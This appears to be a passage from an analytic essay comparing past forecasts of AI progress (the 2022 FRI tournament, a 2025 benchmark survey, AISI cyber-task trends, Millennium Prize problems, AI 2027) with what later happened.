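The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that searched their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Epoch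 AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws may mainly be that it makes fewer false reports, since a model that can exploit a flaw can also confirm that it is real.

Forecasts of AI's overall hacking ability went out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that the length of security tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months (a 2.8-fold increase per year). In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months (almost sixfold per year). Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

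### What experts said in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has the best record of formal forecasts to compare with events. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI and other fields, and others were "superforecasters", who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting contests. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to what later happened in AI:

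| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. Events that a forecaster gives a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 cases. But the four outcomes don't count as four separate mistakes, because scores on AI tests tend to rise together. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

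Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Both methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than continuing the trend.

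The forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

### One year ahead

Shorter-term forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who predicted, around the start of 2025, the best scores AI would reach that year. Most were recruited through an AI newsletter and the social media of its founder organisation. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

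| Benchmark | Score when the survey began, including OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

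Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so these results don't help settle who is right about the longer term.

The same survey's forecasts were less accurate for outcomes outside the tests. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

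### The great problems of mathematics

FRI later asked a panel of AI experts about harder problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. FRI asked how likely AI was to solve another, or to help substantially in solving it. It collected the answers for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) between 18 August and 15 September 2025, after the olympiad result. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, give the experts' median probability as 60 percent by 2040. For 2030, the experts and the superforecasters both gave a median of about 20 percent.

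About a year later, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. Scientific American described it as the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, followed on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

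A 20 percent forecast isn't refuted when the event happens, because one in five such events should happen. But the panel's 20 percent covered more than five years. If the chance was the same each year, it was about 4 percent for the first year, or between 6 and 7 percent allowing for a rule that excludes late solutions. The panel would have given two solutions in 15 months an even lower probability.

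The Clay institute's rule also shows how a forecast can answer its question correctly and still be wrong about AI. The institute accepts a solution only after at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally agree with it. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that because of this rule he put only 2 percent on a solution by 2027, but 40 percent by 2030. His 2027 forecast will almost certainly count as correct, even though AI has produced the proofs.

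Mayland's higher figure for 2030 came mainly from a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, and later press reports suggested that it was Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it about 20 months after the remark. The forecast was unusually specific, and it was close on both the problem and the date. Hassabis knew what his researchers were working on. But the heads of AI companies make many predictions, and people remember the ones that come true.

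### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Early AI researchers were often far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later.

*AI 2027*, an influential scenario from 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared it with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the scenario implied that AI could complete tasks more than 100 times longer than either company reported. Extrapolations of METR's trend gave task lengths that were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

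Yet Mowshowitz considers METR's finding about Anthropic to be several months ahead of the same scenario. He and Naam can both be right, because Mowshowitz is describing how fast models improve on well-defined tasks, while Naam is describing how much real research they can finish alone. Real projects have vague goals and depend on other people's unfinished work. Naam's comparison shows that success on METR's tasks doesn't mean models can finish real projects of the same length, but it doesn't show that METR's trend is wrong for the tasks it covers.

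Forecasters may also be overestimating how fast driverless taxis will spread. Driverless taxis provided 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and the median expert on FRI's panel expected 7.3 percent in 2027. Mayland expected 2.2 percent, which would mean the share doubling every year. He thinks experts tend to forget that a company has to build the cars and get permission city by city.

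### Wrong about the date or wrong about the order

A forecaster can be wrong about when an ability will arrive or about which of several abilities will arrive first. When growth is exponential, a small error in timing produces a large error in the predicted level of ability. Cotra's revision from 24 to 100 hours is about two doublings, which take six to nine months at the rates METR has measured since 2023 and 2024. The experts who gave olympiad gold a low probability were also wrong about timing, since few people doubted that AI would win it eventually.

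The argument that evolution's products are unforeseeable doesn't fit this pattern very well. If chance and chaos were the main obstacle, forecasts of AI's scores should have been too high about as often as they were too low. In the 2022 tournament, both groups' forecasts were too low on all four AI tests. That looks more like caution, which forecasters can correct, than a limit on what anyone could have known. The argument fits the arrival of Mythos Preview better, because a sudden gain in exploiting flaws resembles a rare innovation whose timing nobody can predict.

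The argument mainly predicts that forecasters will misjudge the order in which abilities improve, since it holds that accidents decide which abilities appear at all. There is less evidence on order, but it suggests that forecasters did fairly well. In the 2025 survey, models started at about 24 percent on both FrontierMath and OSWorld. The median forecast was a rise of 36 points on OSWorld and 16 on FrontierMath, and the actual rises were 48 and 17. Forecasters also correctly picked Cybench as the benchmark with the second-largest gain. Four percentage scores are too few to prove much, and some people answered before the organisers had added o3's results.

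The best-known long-range forecast of the order in which AI would gain abilities is Moravec's, that machines would master abstract reasoning before the skills of a one-year-old. AI has now solved two of the great problems of mathematics, while general models are still learning to handle objects in simulators. With this in mind, Mayland reminded himself when forecasting that a problem people find extremely hard might be relatively easy for a machine, and he named underestimating this as one way his forecast could fail.

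Erdil's more detailed version has had mixed results so far. He expected AI to automate mathematics, software and parts of senior management early. The predictions about mathematics and software have held up well, but METR's tests of judgement suggest that AI's ability to choose what is worth doing is lagging behind, as one would expect from Narayanan's emphasis on quick and accurate feedback. However, these tests cover only a few kinds of research decision, and managers do much else.

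Nearly all of these forecasts concern abilities that somebody had already thought to measure. MATH, MMLU and the olympiad existed before the 2022 tournament, and developers were trying to do well on them. If the evolutionary argument is right, the biggest surprises should be among abilities that nobody selected for. To test the argument on such abilities, forecasters would have to take new tasks that no developer has seen and rank them by how well the next model will do.
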